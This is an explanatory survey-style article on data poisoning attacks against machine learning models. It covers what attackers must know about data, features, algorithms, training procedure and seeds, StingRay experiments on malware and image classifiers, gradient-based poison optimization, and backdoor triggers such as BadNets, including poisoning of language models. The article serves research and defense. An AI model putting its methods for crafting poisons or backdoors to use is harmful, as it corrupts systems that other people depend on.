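# Attacker Knowledge and Transferability in Data Poisoning Attacks

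## How data poisoning works and what the attacker has to guess

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds examples to a machine learning model's training set, or alters existing ones, so that the trained model does something the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models. An added or altered example is called a poison. The victim is the party that trains on the poisoned data, or the resulting model. The poison budget is the number or share of training examples the attacker controls.

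Attackers can poison training data because few developers produce all of it themselves. Developers scrape images from the web and download public datasets, and security companies collect malware from honeypots, which are machines left vulnerable on purpose. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out that systems that retrain on data gathered during use are also exposed. For example, PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, let users mark its classifications as right or wrong. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) notes that a malicious user could submit false corrections.

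None of these routes lets an outsider see the rest of the data or the training run. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), a study of image classifiers, makes the fairly standard assumption that the attacker can change some training images but has no access to the victim's architecture, optimizer or training procedure. The attacker therefore has to predict how a poison will affect training without being able to observe it.

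### How a model learns

A model such as an image classifier is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, a training program feeds the model a batch of labeled examples and computes a loss, a number that is higher the further the model's answers are from the labels. The program then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise for a small increase in each weight. It adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch. Each example therefore has a small effect on the weights. In a poisoning attack, the attacker supplies examples whose combined effect on the weights is one the victim did not intend.

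Most layers of a neural network form the feature extractor, which turns the input into a vector of internal features. The last layer makes the decision from that vector. A victim who trains from scratch starts with random weights in every layer, while one who fine-tunes starts from a checkpoint, a saved and often public set of weights, and continues training on new data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes fine-tuning as the case where the victim leaves the downloaded feature extractor unchanged and trains only the classifier on top. Other victims also update the extractor, which makes a large difference to some attacks. Large language models go through pretraining on bulk text, fine-tuning, and preference alignment, which trains the model toward answers that people prefer. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and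 colleagues, 2025) treats each stage as a point where an attacker could introduce poisons.

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models. The victim chooses the training recipe, which includes the optimizer, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and whether to crop or flip the images at random. A random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

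### What attackers aim for

The crudest aim is general damage, where the model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. An attacker might want a street-sign classifier to routinely confuse stop signs with speed limit signs, or a spam filter to become so unreliable that its owner turns it off. Routine tests tend to reveal this kind of damage because they measure the drop in accuracy.

A targeted attack changes a model's answer for one or a few chosen inputs without affecting its ordinary accuracy. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who wants a security system to classify one particular piece of luggage as safe. The attacker alters a small fraction of the training images so slightly that a human checker would still label them correctly, which makes them clean-label poisons. The system passes its validation tests and works normally in service, except that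 it classifies that piece of luggage as safe.

In a backdoor attack, the model answers normally unless an input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker, in which case it gives the answer the attacker planted. In experiments, the trigger has been a small patch in the corner of an image or, for face recognition, a pair of sunglasses or earrings. The attacker has to alter the training data and later the input. However, as Geiping and colleagues observe, the attacker does not need to know beforehand which input that will be.

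The usual measure for targeted and backdoor attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the victim model does what the attacker wanted. Studies differ in what they count as a success. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), a study of clean-label attacks on image classifiers, counts an attempt only if the victim gives the target input the exact label the attacker chose, not just any wrong label.

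### The attack as a two-level problem

Researchers usually write poisoning as one optimization problem inside another. Let D be the clean training data, P the poisons and θ the weights. The victim, who does not know that P is there, trains on everything and ends up with the weights that make the training loss L as low as possible:

θ(P) = the θ that minimizes L(θ; D ∪ P)

The attacker has a second loss, G, which is low when the model does what the attacker wants. For a targeted attack it measures how far the model is from giving the target input x the false label y. The attacker's problem is then:

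choose P to minimize G(θ(P); x, y)

The attacker never changes θ directly, so the poisons affect G only through the weights that the victim's training produces. The choice of P is also limited, for example by a poison budget or a cap on how much each pixel may change.

Huang and colleagues use this formulation for targeted attacks, and changing G adapts it to the other aims. For general damage, the attacker maximizes the model's error on a sample of ordinary inputs. For a backdoor, G is evaluated on inputs that carry the trigger. Targeted and backdoor attackers often add a term that keeps accuracy on ordinary inputs high to avoid detection. The formulation remains standard. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses it in a survey of threats to large pretrained models, and Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) use it in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses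 in Regression Settings* for models that predict a number.

Real training does not find the exact minimum, so it is more accurate to name the procedure itself. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) does this by writing the attacker's objective as a function of the output of the training algorithm. With the random seed s added, the problem becomes:

choose P to minimize G(Train(D ∪ P, s); x, y)

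Nearly every symbol here can hide something from the attacker.

- D, the clean data. The attacker may have seen all of it, some of it or none.
- The model, whose architecture fixes what θ is and how a change in the weights alters the answers.
- Train, the procedure, including the recipe and any filter that removes suspicious examples.
- s, the seed. The victim may not have chosen it yet, so the attacker needs poisons that work on average over many possible runs.
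- x, the target input. A camera may photograph the bag from a different angle or in different light from the picture the attacker planned with.

Cinà and colleagues draw attention to the last of these because researchers often overlook it. Several well-known targeted attacks, including *Witches' Brew*, optimize the poisons for a particular test image and are then tested on that same image, so the results don't show whether the attack would still work if the image changed slightly.

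Studies differ in their assumptions about the rest. Geiping and colleagues first assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture, but not the starting weights, batch order or random augmentation. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume what they call a worst case, in which the attacker knows the data, features, model and objective. Their attacker does not know the victim's defense.

### A threshold that moves

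A classifier with one numeric input illustrates the effect of a wrong guess. Suppose it separates class A from class B with a threshold midway between the two class means. Class A has 9 points with mean 0 and class B has mean 10, so the threshold is 5. A target at 5.4 falls on the B side, and the attacker wants the classifier to label it A.

The attacker needs to add only one poison, a point at 10 with the label A. Class A now has 10 points that sum to 10, so its mean rises to 1 and the threshold moves to (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. The target is below this threshold, so its classification changes to A.

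Suppose that class A really has 99 points. The same poison raises the mean only to 10/100 = 0.1 and the threshold to 5.05. The target stays in B and the attack fails, although the attacker calculated correctly for the data they assumed. In general, with n clean points in class A, a poison at position p moves the threshold from 5 to 5 + p/(2(n + 1)). With 99 clean points, the attacker would need nine poisons at 10, or one beyond 80, which would be far outside both classes and easy to spot.

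The attacker can be wrong about more than the number of clean points. In the cases below, every clean A point is at exactly 0 and every B point is at exactly 10.

| What the attacker guessed wrong | Threshold in the victim's model | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 5.4, flips to A |
| Clean data: 99 points in class A, not 9 | 5.05 | 5.4, stays B |
| Model: midpoint between medians, not means | 5 | 5.4, stays B |
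| Procedure: victim first drops points more than 6 away from their class mean | 5 | 5.4, stays B |
| Seed: victim sets aside a random fifth of the data, and the poison falls in it | 5 | 5.4, stays B |
| Target input: arrives as 5.6, not 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.6, stays B |

The seed differs from the other unknowns, which have definite answers that the attacker might find out. An attacker who knows that the victim holds back a random fifth of the data can expect to succeed in four runs out of five, but cannot tell whether the victim's run will be one of them.

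### Acting through a run that has not happened yet

Evasion is a better-known kind of attack, in which the attacker alters an input to fool a trained model. The model does not change during the attack, so an attacker who has a copy can compute how each pixel affects the answer, and one who can only send queries can use the answers to adjust the next attempt.

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker supplies the poisoned data before the victim's training run starts, so the weights that will process the target do not exist yet. The attacker also may not get a second attempt. The advantage is that, except in backdoor attacks, the attacker does not have to tamper with the input when the model is in use.

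The delay also makes the calculation hard. To know exactly how a small change to one poison alters the final model, the attacker would have to trace that change through the whole training run, which takes roughly 100,000 steps for the small image networks in *MetaPoison*. Practical attacks on deep networks therefore approximate the calculation. Even an exact calculation for one run would not guarantee that the poison works in another. Huang and colleagues found that poisons crafted on a single network fitted its weights at that stage of training and failed to steer freshly initialized networks.

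Full knowledge makes the attacker's problem easier, but it is still difficult. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) gave the attacker complete information about one of the simplest classifiers in use. Their attacks lowered predictive performance on most of eight datasets, but certifying that an attack was the best possible remained difficult. A known attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the damage a poisoner could do, and a failed attack does not prove that the victim is safe.

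### Substitute data and surrogate models

An attacker who cannot see the victim's training run can stage a similar one. The attacker collects substitute data, trains or downloads a surrogate model, crafts poisons that work on it and hopes that they transfer, meaning that they also work on the victim. Muñoz-González and colleagues include this in the two-level problem by putting hats on the clean data and the weights to show that the attacker solves it with their own versions rather than the victim's. The attacker measures perceived success on the surrogate, which can differ from actual success on the victim's model. In the threshold example, an attacker who assumes 9 points perceives a success rate of 100 percent but achieves zero against a victim with 99. The common labels white-box, gray-box and black-box roughly indicate whether the attacker has to replace none, part or almost all of the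 victim in this way.

Cinà and colleagues credit the idea of surrogates in poisoning to two early papers. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. They assumed that the victim retrains the filter on incoming mail, perhaps weekly, and that the attacker's messages enter the training set correctly labelled as spam. The attacker fills these messages with words that legitimate mail is likely to contain. After retraining, the filter treats those words as signs of spam and starts to keep legitimate messages out of the inbox.

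The attacker needs to know which words the victim's mail contains but cannot read it. Nelson and colleagues therefore took words from other sources. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet newsgroup posts. The Usenet list was shorter but did clearly more harm, because it included the slang and common misspellings that people use in email. With 1 percent of the training messages under the attacker's control, the Usenet attack caused the filter to misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. The percentage makes the attack look somewhat smaller than it was, because the attack messages were very long. At 2 percent of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together.

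When the attacker wanted to block one email and guessed 30 percent of its words, the attack changed how the filter classified 60 percent of the 20 target emails. SpamBayes is unusually easy to attack with imperfect guesses because it scores each word independently of the others. A wrong word does almost nothing to weaken the attack, and the attacker doesn't need to train a substitute filter. NIST lists the attack as white-box, with the training data known to the attacker. That fits the dictionary version poorly, since its attacker may know only the language of the victim's mail.

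*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) studied a classifier in which training examples do interact. A support vector machine sets the boundary between two classes using the examples closest to that boundary, so the effect of a poisoned example depends on where the other examples lie. The attack starts with a mislabeled example and moves it step by step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error on a separate set of examples. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, a single poisoned example raised the error from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. The training set held only 100 digits, so one example could have a large effect, as in the threshold example.

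Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker the victim's exact training data, which they called "generally, an unrealistic assumption". They wrote that a real attacker could instead use a substitute set drawn from the same distribution, citing the spam filter work for the idea, but they did not test how much this would weaken the attack. *Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?* (2018) adds that the substitute should come from the same source as the victim's own samples. For example, someone attacking a malware detector might collect samples with a honeypot.

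An attacker may not know the training data or the learning algorithm. Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguished an attacker who knows the algorithm but needs substitute data from one who has the data, perhaps because it is public, but needs a substitute algorithm. To their knowledge, nobody had yet tested whether poisons made against one learning algorithm work against another. Their experiments on spam, malware and handwritten digits showed that they can.

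## Dimensions of attacker knowledge: data, features, algorithm, training procedure and seeds

Muñoz-González and colleagues specified what their attackers lacked, but many papers on poisoning sum up the attacker's knowledge in one of three labels. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the whole system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings the victim chooses before training, such as the learning rate). A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system, but may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. Gray-box covers everything in between. One such attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, and another the weights but not the training data.

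The part about sending inputs suits evasion better than poisoning, because a poisoner has no finished model to query unless the victim is retraining one already in use.

### The same label for different attackers

Researchers use "gray-box" for different kinds of attackers. Geiping and colleagues' gray-box attacker knows the architecture but not the details of the training run. In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020), a study of linear regression, the gray-box attacker lacks the training set but has another dataset from the same distribution. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, attack models that learn tasks one after another. Their gray-box attacker knows the architecture and has some similar data, but neither the weights nor the exact data for the task under attack.

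The gray-box attacker in *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration* (2022) may know everything except the defense, including the features, architecture, weights and training data. Zhao and colleagues would call that attacker white-box, because their definition of white-box does not mention defenses.

The meanings of "white-box" and "black-box" vary too. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls an attacker "white-box" if they know the data, features, algorithm and weights "at least partially", which could include several of the gray-box attackers above. Zhao and colleagues' black-box attacker learns about the model by querying it. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) rules out queries but lets its black-box attacker know the features.

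Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) compared attacks on image classifiers under standard conditions in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* In their benchmark, "black-box" means only that the victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's. They pretrained both models on the same images with the same recipe, so the attacker was still quite well informed. They also applied the label inconsistently to earlier work. Their table lists the convex polytope attack as having black-box tests in its original paper, but they write elsewhere that the paper did not consider that scenario.

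Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that the word "poisoning" is ambiguous. Some researchers use it only for tampering with training data. Others also use it when attackers run the training themselves and hand over a finished model, in which case they don't have to guess the training procedure.

### Knowledge as a list of four items

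Demontis and colleagues describe the attacker's knowledge κ more precisely, as a list:

κ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, X is the set of features, f is the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimizes, and w is the learned weights. As before, a hat marks an item that the attacker can only approximate. Their white-box attacker has all four items exactly, while their black-box attacker has

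κ̂ = (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ)

X has no hat because this attacker knows the features, which for an image classifier are simply the pixels.

In this notation, the two attackers of Muñoz-González and colleagues have (D̂, X, f, ŵ) and (D, X, f̂, ŵ). Both include ŵ because the weights result from training, so an error in the data or the algorithm carries over to them.

A poisoner could calculate the clean model's weights from D, X and f if the model is simple and its loss has a single minimum, but a neural network's weights also depend on the random seed.

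### The FAIL model

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, give the example of a commercial malware detector. Its architecture may be public while its training data, collected from customers' computers, is private. Some of its features, such as the system calls a program makes, may be known, and others, such as reputation scores, may be secret. None of the three labels describes an attacker in this position well. The FAIL model describes the attacker along four dimensions:

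- **Features:** the features that the attacker can read.
- **Algorithm:** the learning algorithm that the attacker uses to craft poisons, which may differ from the victim's.
- **Instances:** the labeled training examples that the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** the features that the attacker can change.

Leverage is what the attacker can change in each poison, as opposed to what the attacker knows. For example, Suciu and colleagues attacked a system that uses tweets and public vulnerability databases to predict which software vulnerabilities will be exploited. The attacker can read both sources but can change only what appears on Twitter. Leverage is also separate from the poison budget, which limits the number of poisons.

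Suciu and colleagues used the four dimensions to look for unstated assumptions in earlier papers. They found that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had assumed an attacker who knows and can change every feature. Muñoz-González and colleagues had tested substitute data and algorithms, but not an attacker with limited access to the features.

### Training procedure, seeds and the target

Neither scheme covers the training procedure in much detail. FAIL puts hyperparameters under "algorithm", so a wrong learning rate and a wrong type of model fall in the same category. *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration* lists hyperparameters separately. Fendley and colleagues note that many data poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which lets researchers test whether the attack works for that procedure.

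This assumption can make an attack look much stronger than it is. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the convex polytope attack succeeded 88 percent of the time in a setup close to the original, but only 19 percent of the time when the victim's training included random crops and flips.

Neither scheme has a separate category for random seeds or for the target input. Suciu and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the target's features. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that an attack called feature collision succeeded 92 percent of the time on the exact target image but only 7 percent of the time on its mirror image.

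The table below combines the dimensions. It includes the victim's defense, which NIST counts as part of white-box knowledge, and leverage, although leverage is a form of control rather than knowledge.

| Dimension | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The victim uses a public dataset that the attacker has downloaded | The attacker has a tenth of the data, or similar data | The data is private and the attacker has nothing like it |
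| Features | Image pixels | An app's permissions, but not its reputation score | Only that the system scans apps |
| Learning algorithm and architecture | The exact network and loss | A neural network with an unknown number of layers | Could be a neural network or a decision tree |
| Weights | A public feature extractor that the victim leaves unchanged | The checkpoint that the victim will fine-tune | Random starting weights that the victim has not yet drawn |
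| Training procedure | The victim's training script | The optimizer, but not the augmentation | No settings |
| Random seed | The seed, with software that repeats runs exactly | The seed, with software that does not | A seed that the victim has not yet chosen |
| Target input | The exact image file | The same bag in a different photo | Only that the target will be a bag |
| Defense | The filter and its threshold | The type of filter | Whether there is a filter |
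| Leverage (control) | Can change every feature | Can change tweets but not database entries | Can change nothing |

### How StingRay works

Suciu and colleagues built StingRay, a targeted clean-label poisoning attack, to measure the effect of each FAIL dimension. The attacker wants the model to mislabel one target, such as a malicious Android app.

1. The attacker trains a surrogate model on whatever data is available.
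2. The attacker picks an example that resembles the target but already has the desired label. For the malicious app, this is a similar benign app.
3. The attacker gives this example some of the target's features. For apps, these are about ten items such as permissions. For images, the attacker changes the pixels slightly so that the surrogate's internal features move closer to the target's.
4. The attacker adds the poison to the surrogate's training data, updates the surrogate and checks the target's label. If it has not changed, the attacker makes another poison, up to a fixed limit.

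The attacker launches the attack only if it works on the surrogate without lowering its overall performance too much.

The attacker does not control the labels and has to guess whether the poisons will keep the labels the attack needs. Suciu and colleagues tested this by modifying real apps and submitting them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Of 11,847 modified apps whose originals counted as benign, 89 percent still counted as benign.

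Besides perceived success, Suciu and colleagues report two success rates on the victim, each as a share of all attempts. Actual success is the rate when the attacker launches only the attempts that worked on the surrogate, and potential success is what the rate would be if the attacker launched every attempt.

### Results on the malware detector

The malware experiments used Drebin, an Android malware detector with a linear support vector machine and 545,333 features. The victim trained from scratch on 85,148 apps plus the poisons. Suciu and colleagues ran 1,717 attacks per experiment, each using at most 425 poisons (0.5 percent of the training set).

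| Attacker's limitation | Perceived | Actual | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% | 5% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% | 13% |
| Uses a different algorithm to train a linear model | 42% | 33% | 42% |
| Does not know the hyperparameters | 38% | 35% | 48% |
| Has 10% of the training apps | 69% | 27% | 27% |
| Has 8,514 similar apps, none from the training set | 53% | 21% | 24% |
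| Has 43,865 similar apps, none from the training set | 36% | 29% | 39% |
| Can change 40% of the features and has 851 apps | 73% | 12% | 13% |
| Can change 40% of the features and has 8,514 apps | 49% | 16% | 17% |
| Can change 40% of the features and has all 85,148 apps | 32% | 32% | 32% |

Missing features weakened the attack most. An attacker who knew only 20 percent of the features saw 79 percent success on the surrogate but achieved 3 percent on the victim. Suciu and colleagues explain that a surrogate trained on so few features is a very inaccurate copy of the victim. They suggest that keeping features secret is the most promising defense for a linear classifier like this one.

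Whenever the attacker in these experiments gained more features or more data, the attack's actual success rose and its perceived success fell.

The rows for limited leverage help explain this. In successful attacks, the attacker used 50 poisons on average with 851 apps and 79 with all 85,148. Fifty poisons are about 6 percent of the attacker's 851 apps, but less than 0.06 percent of the victim's 85,148. As with the moving threshold, a small training set is easier to shift than a large one. A small surrogate also leads the attacker to stop too early, because StingRay stops adding poisons soon after the surrogate produces the desired classification.

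The small surrogate also exaggerated the side effects. Its overall performance fell to 67 percent of its original level, while the victim's stayed at 99 percent.

Poor knowledge can also make an attacker give up too soon. The attacker who did not know the hyperparameters succeeded in 35 percent of attempts. In another 13 percent, the poisons would have worked on the victim, but the attacker withheld them because they failed on the surrogate. The potential success rate was therefore 48 percent, almost as high as with full knowledge.

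### Limits that knowledge does not remove

Full knowledge did not make up for being able to change only some of the features. An attacker who knew everything about Drebin but could change only the features in an app's manifest file, about 40 percent of the total, succeeded 32 percent of the time instead of 50. An attacker with full knowledge of the vulnerability predictor, who could influence only its Twitter features, succeeded 6 percent of the time. Attacks on a system that predicts data breaches succeeded 63 percent of the time in one scenario but 5 percent in another where the attacker could influence fewer features.

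Suciu and colleagues also tested defenses against this fully informed attacker. One of them, RONI (Reject On Negative Impact), removes training examples that lower overall accuracy. It corrected none of the 97 successful malware attacks on which it finished running. A version that looks for examples affecting the target corrected 15 percent of these attacks, 40 percent of the attacks on the vulnerability predictor, and 20 percent of the attacks on the breach predictor. This version requires knowing which input was misclassified, so it is useful only after someone has noticed the attack.

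Another defense, which compares models trained on data from different periods, corrected 55 percent of the breach attacks but reduced performance to 91 percent of its original level. On Drebin, it rejected all the training data.

### Results on the image classifier

The image experiments used a small neural network and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Suciu and colleagues chose 100 targets and allowed at most 64 poisons for each. They updated an already trained network with batches that contained the poisons, rather than training the victim from scratch.

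| Attacker's limitation | Perceived | Actual | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 70% | 74% |
| Sees the central 39% of each image | 87% | 63% | 67% |
| Sees the central 66% of each image | 84% | 71% | 74% |
| Surrogate has one hidden layer fewer | 83% | 65% | 68% |
| Surrogate has narrower layers | 75% | 67% | 72% |
| Has 35,000 of the 50,000 training images | 73% | 68% | 76% |
| Has 80% of the training images plus similar ones, 45,000 in total | 82% | 69% | 74% |
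| Has 80% of the training images plus similar ones, 50,000 in total | 70% | 62% | 68% |
| Can change 25% of each image | 80% | 70% | 72% |
| Can change 50% of each image | 80% | 71% | 76% |
| Can change 75% of each image | 83% | 78% | 79% |

(One of the paper's captions gives 39 and 66 percent as the hidden part of the image. However, removing a frame of 6 or 3 pixels from a 32-by-32 image leaves exactly those shares visible.)

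No limitation came close to stopping the attack. A wrong architecture reduced actual success from 70 percent to 65 or 67 percent, and Suciu and colleagues conclude that keeping the architecture secret gives little protection. But their surrogates were only slightly smaller versions of the victim's network. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested several other attacks on architectures that the attacker had not used, and most of these attacks succeeded less than 20 percent of the time.

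Hiding features also mattered much less than for malware. Suciu and colleagues suggest this is because the edges of a photo are less specific to the individual image.

An evasion attack on a handwritten-digit classifier depended much more on the attacker's knowledge than StingRay did, though the comparison is rough because the datasets differ. With full knowledge, the evasion attack succeeded 80 percent of the time. Perceived and potential success were equal in that case because no training run came between the attacker's test and the real attack. When the attacker saw only about a third of each image, perceived success was 67 percent and potential success was 3 percent. With a surrogate that had one layer fewer, the figures were 99 and 10 percent.

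### When training does not repeat itself

The attacker with no limitations had the victim's data, architecture and settings, but perceived a success rate of 78 percent and achieved only 70 percent. Suciu and colleagues traced the difference to their software, which did not process the training examples in the same order every time. As a result, the weights and the effect of the poisons varied from run to run.

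When the surrogate and victim training runs were meant to be identical, 12 of the 100 attacks worked on one model but not the other. Eight worked only on the surrogate and four only on the victim. With the narrower surrogate, the total was 13, so that error in the architecture added almost nothing to the disagreement. With the shallower surrogate, it was 21.

On the malware detector, perceived, actual and potential success were equal for the attacker with full knowledge. A linear support vector machine has a single best boundary for a given dataset, so retraining should produce practically the same model.

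### Why more knowledge does not always bring more success

Success on images did not rise steadily with knowledge. Potential success was 76 percent for the attacker with 35,000 of the training images and 74 percent for the one with all 50,000. When Suciu and colleagues increased the attacker's total from 45,000 to 50,000 images by adding images from outside the victim's training set, actual success fell from 69 to 62 percent. They think the attacker became more likely to build poisons from images the victim did not have, and that a poison works better when the original image is also in the victim's training set.

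Less leverage also sometimes helped. An attacker who could change 75 percent of each image succeeded 78 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for one who could change all of it. Suciu and colleagues suggest that smaller changes made the poisons less conspicuous as a group.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiments had only 100 targets each. At a success rate of 70 percent, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The larger malware experiments showed no such reversals in actual success.

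Liu and Ditzler also found little difference between levels of knowledge in one of their experiments. They tried to make a model forget how to tell apart two handwritten digits while learning later tasks. With 5 percent poisons, accuracy on the old task fell from 87 percent to 66 percent under the white-box attack, 67 percent under the gray-box attack and 64 percent under the black-box attack. These differences were smaller than the margins of error, which were around 4 points.

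Demontis and colleagues describe white-box tests as giving empirical upper bounds on the damage an attack can do. This would be true of an ideal attacker, who could ignore any information that did not help. But StingRay does not search for the best possible poisons, so extra information can lead it to choose worse ones. A less informed attacker could therefore do better than StingRay does with full knowledge, even with the same method.

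## How much knowledge heuristic and optimized poisons need

StingRay's attacker tests each poison on a surrogate model. A heuristic poison requires no computation on a model because it comes from a fixed rule, such as giving an image the wrong label. Making an optimized poison takes far more computation than StingRay's tests, since the attacker adjusts an example until a calculation on a model shows the desired effect on training. How much the attacker has to know depends on what goes into that calculation.

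### Poisons made by a fixed rule

The simplest rule is to flip labels at random. The attacker needs to know which labels exist and have some way to change them. The survey by Cinà and colleagues reports that random flips can do far less damage than the best possible choice of flips, but that finding the best choice is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for large datasets.

The obvious method for a targeted attack is to add a copy of the target input with the wrong label. Geiping and colleagues point out that deep networks can fit almost any training data, so a victim who trains on the mislabeled copy learns the attacker's label for the target. The attacker needs the target input and control over its label, but no information about the architecture, the other data or the seed. However, Zheng and Li observe in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*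 that the attack fails if the victim does the labeling, because the copy then gets its correct label. A variant called watermarking blends a faint copy of the target into images that keep their own labels. Geiping and colleagues consider both mislabeling and watermarking easy to detect.

The standard rule for a backdoor comes from the BadNets attack. The attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and relabels them as a chosen class, so the model learns to associate the pattern with that class. This again requires little more than knowing the task and its labels. Zhao and colleagues note that such poisons often leave anomalies that a defender can detect.

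Some attackers keep the trigger fixed but carefully choose which examples will carry it. *SAGE* (2026), a study of cleaning poisoned datasets, includes one such attack on image classifiers. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) applies the idea to language models, and choosing the examples took about 76 GPU-hours for one small benchmark.

Most of these rules require the attacker to control labels, which in the FAIL model is closer to leverage than to knowledge. An attacker who can't control labels has to achieve the same effect by changing the examples themselves, and needs a model to work out how to change them.

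### The exact gradient

To improve a single poison p while keeping its label fixed, the attacker needs to know how a small change in p would alter the trained weights θ, and how that change in θ would alter the attacker's loss G. Muñoz-González and colleagues give the standard derivation.

Training ends at weights where the training loss L is as low as possible, so its gradient there is zero:

∇L(θ, p) = 0

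If p changes slightly, the best weights also change, but the gradient at the new optimum must still be zero. The direct effect of p on the gradient and the indirect effect through θ therefore cancel:

∂²L/∂θ∂p + H · dθ/dp = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the weights. It describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Solving for the change in the weights gives

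dθ/dp = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂θ∂p

and the chain rule then gives the effect on the attacker's loss:

dG/dp = −(∂²L/∂θ∂p)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇G

where ∇G is the gradient of G with respect to the weights. The attacker moves p a small step in the direction that lowers G, retrains the model and repeats.

The threshold classifier from earlier shows how the attacker's calculation depends on knowing the data. The mean of class A is the θ that minimizes half the sum of squared distances to the class's points. With n clean points and one poison, H is n + 1 and the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂θ∂p is −1, so dθ/dp = 1/(n + 1). Moving the poison one unit moves the mean by 0.1 with 9 clean points, but by only 0.01 with 99. An attacker who is wrong about the data gets the wrong H and so misjudges the poison's effect.

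To use the formula, an attacker needs the training data, the model and the training loss, including any regularization (a penalty on large weights). A targeted attacker also needs the target input. Costa and colleagues' attacks on logistic regression lowered accuracy by up to 0.29 on one dataset. They suggest that differences in curvature may partly explain why some datasets are easier to poison than others.

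The calculation quickly becomes too large as models grow. For a model with m weights, H has m² entries and inverting it takes time proportional to m³. With a million weights, H would have a trillion entries. Attackers can avoid building H by solving a simpler system of equations, but they still have to train the model almost exactly to its optimum at every step. This is impractical for neural networks, which also have no single optimum.

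Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore replaced the optimum with a limited number of training steps, between 60 and 200 in their experiments. Their method, back-gradient optimization, runs these steps forward, then retraces them backward, adding up the poison's effect on each one. It recomputes the earlier weights instead of storing them. On handwritten digits, with full knowledge and 1,000 clean training images, poisons making up less than 6 percent of the training data almost doubled the error of a logistic regression classifier, a much larger effect than random label flips had. In a more specific attack, less than 4 percent poisoned data raised the error on the digit 8 from about 20 to 50 percent, mostly by making the classifier read 8s as 3s.

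Recent work on exact methods still uses small problems and well-informed attackers. The poisoning test in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) has 100 training points, and the attacker sees all of them and knows the regularization constants.

### When a simple rule works as well

In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked whether attackers need the two-level calculation when the victim is a linear classifier and the aim is general damage. Their alternative, BetaPoisoning, places a poison where examples of one class are densest and labels it as another class. A linear classifier can't bend its boundary around a few points in the middle of a class, so the poisons move the whole boundary.

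The attacker estimates the density from a sample of similar data. To save time, the attacker builds each poison as a weighted mix of existing examples and adjusts only the weights. For handwritten digits, this means choosing about 15 numbers instead of 784 pixel values. The attacker needs neither the victim's training set nor the model's parameters.

Cinà and colleagues compared this rule with two-level attacks that had full knowledge, using the same number of poisons. The victims were support vector machines and logistic regression classifiers trained to distinguish two digits or two kinds of CIFAR-10 photographs. The rule was much faster and did about as much damage as the two-level attacks, sometimes more when the victim used weak regularization. The times below are for poisons that make up 20 percent of the training set.

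| Victim and data | BetaPoisoning | Two-level attack |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, digits | 11 seconds | 123–168 seconds |
| Logistic regression, digits | 11 seconds | 261–460 seconds |
| Support vector machine, photographs | 6–7 seconds | 40–116 seconds |
| Logistic regression, photographs | 7–9 seconds | 1.8–4.9 hours |

The result comes from training sets of only 300 or 400 clean images, and Cinà and colleagues left nonlinear classifiers to future work. A neural network can fit a few odd points with little change to its other predictions, so there is less reason to expect the rule to work there.

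A faster attack doesn't always need less knowledge. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) reports a fast heuristic that came very close to the exact version of the same attack on a linear regression problem. The heuristic saves computing time, but it still needs the data points.

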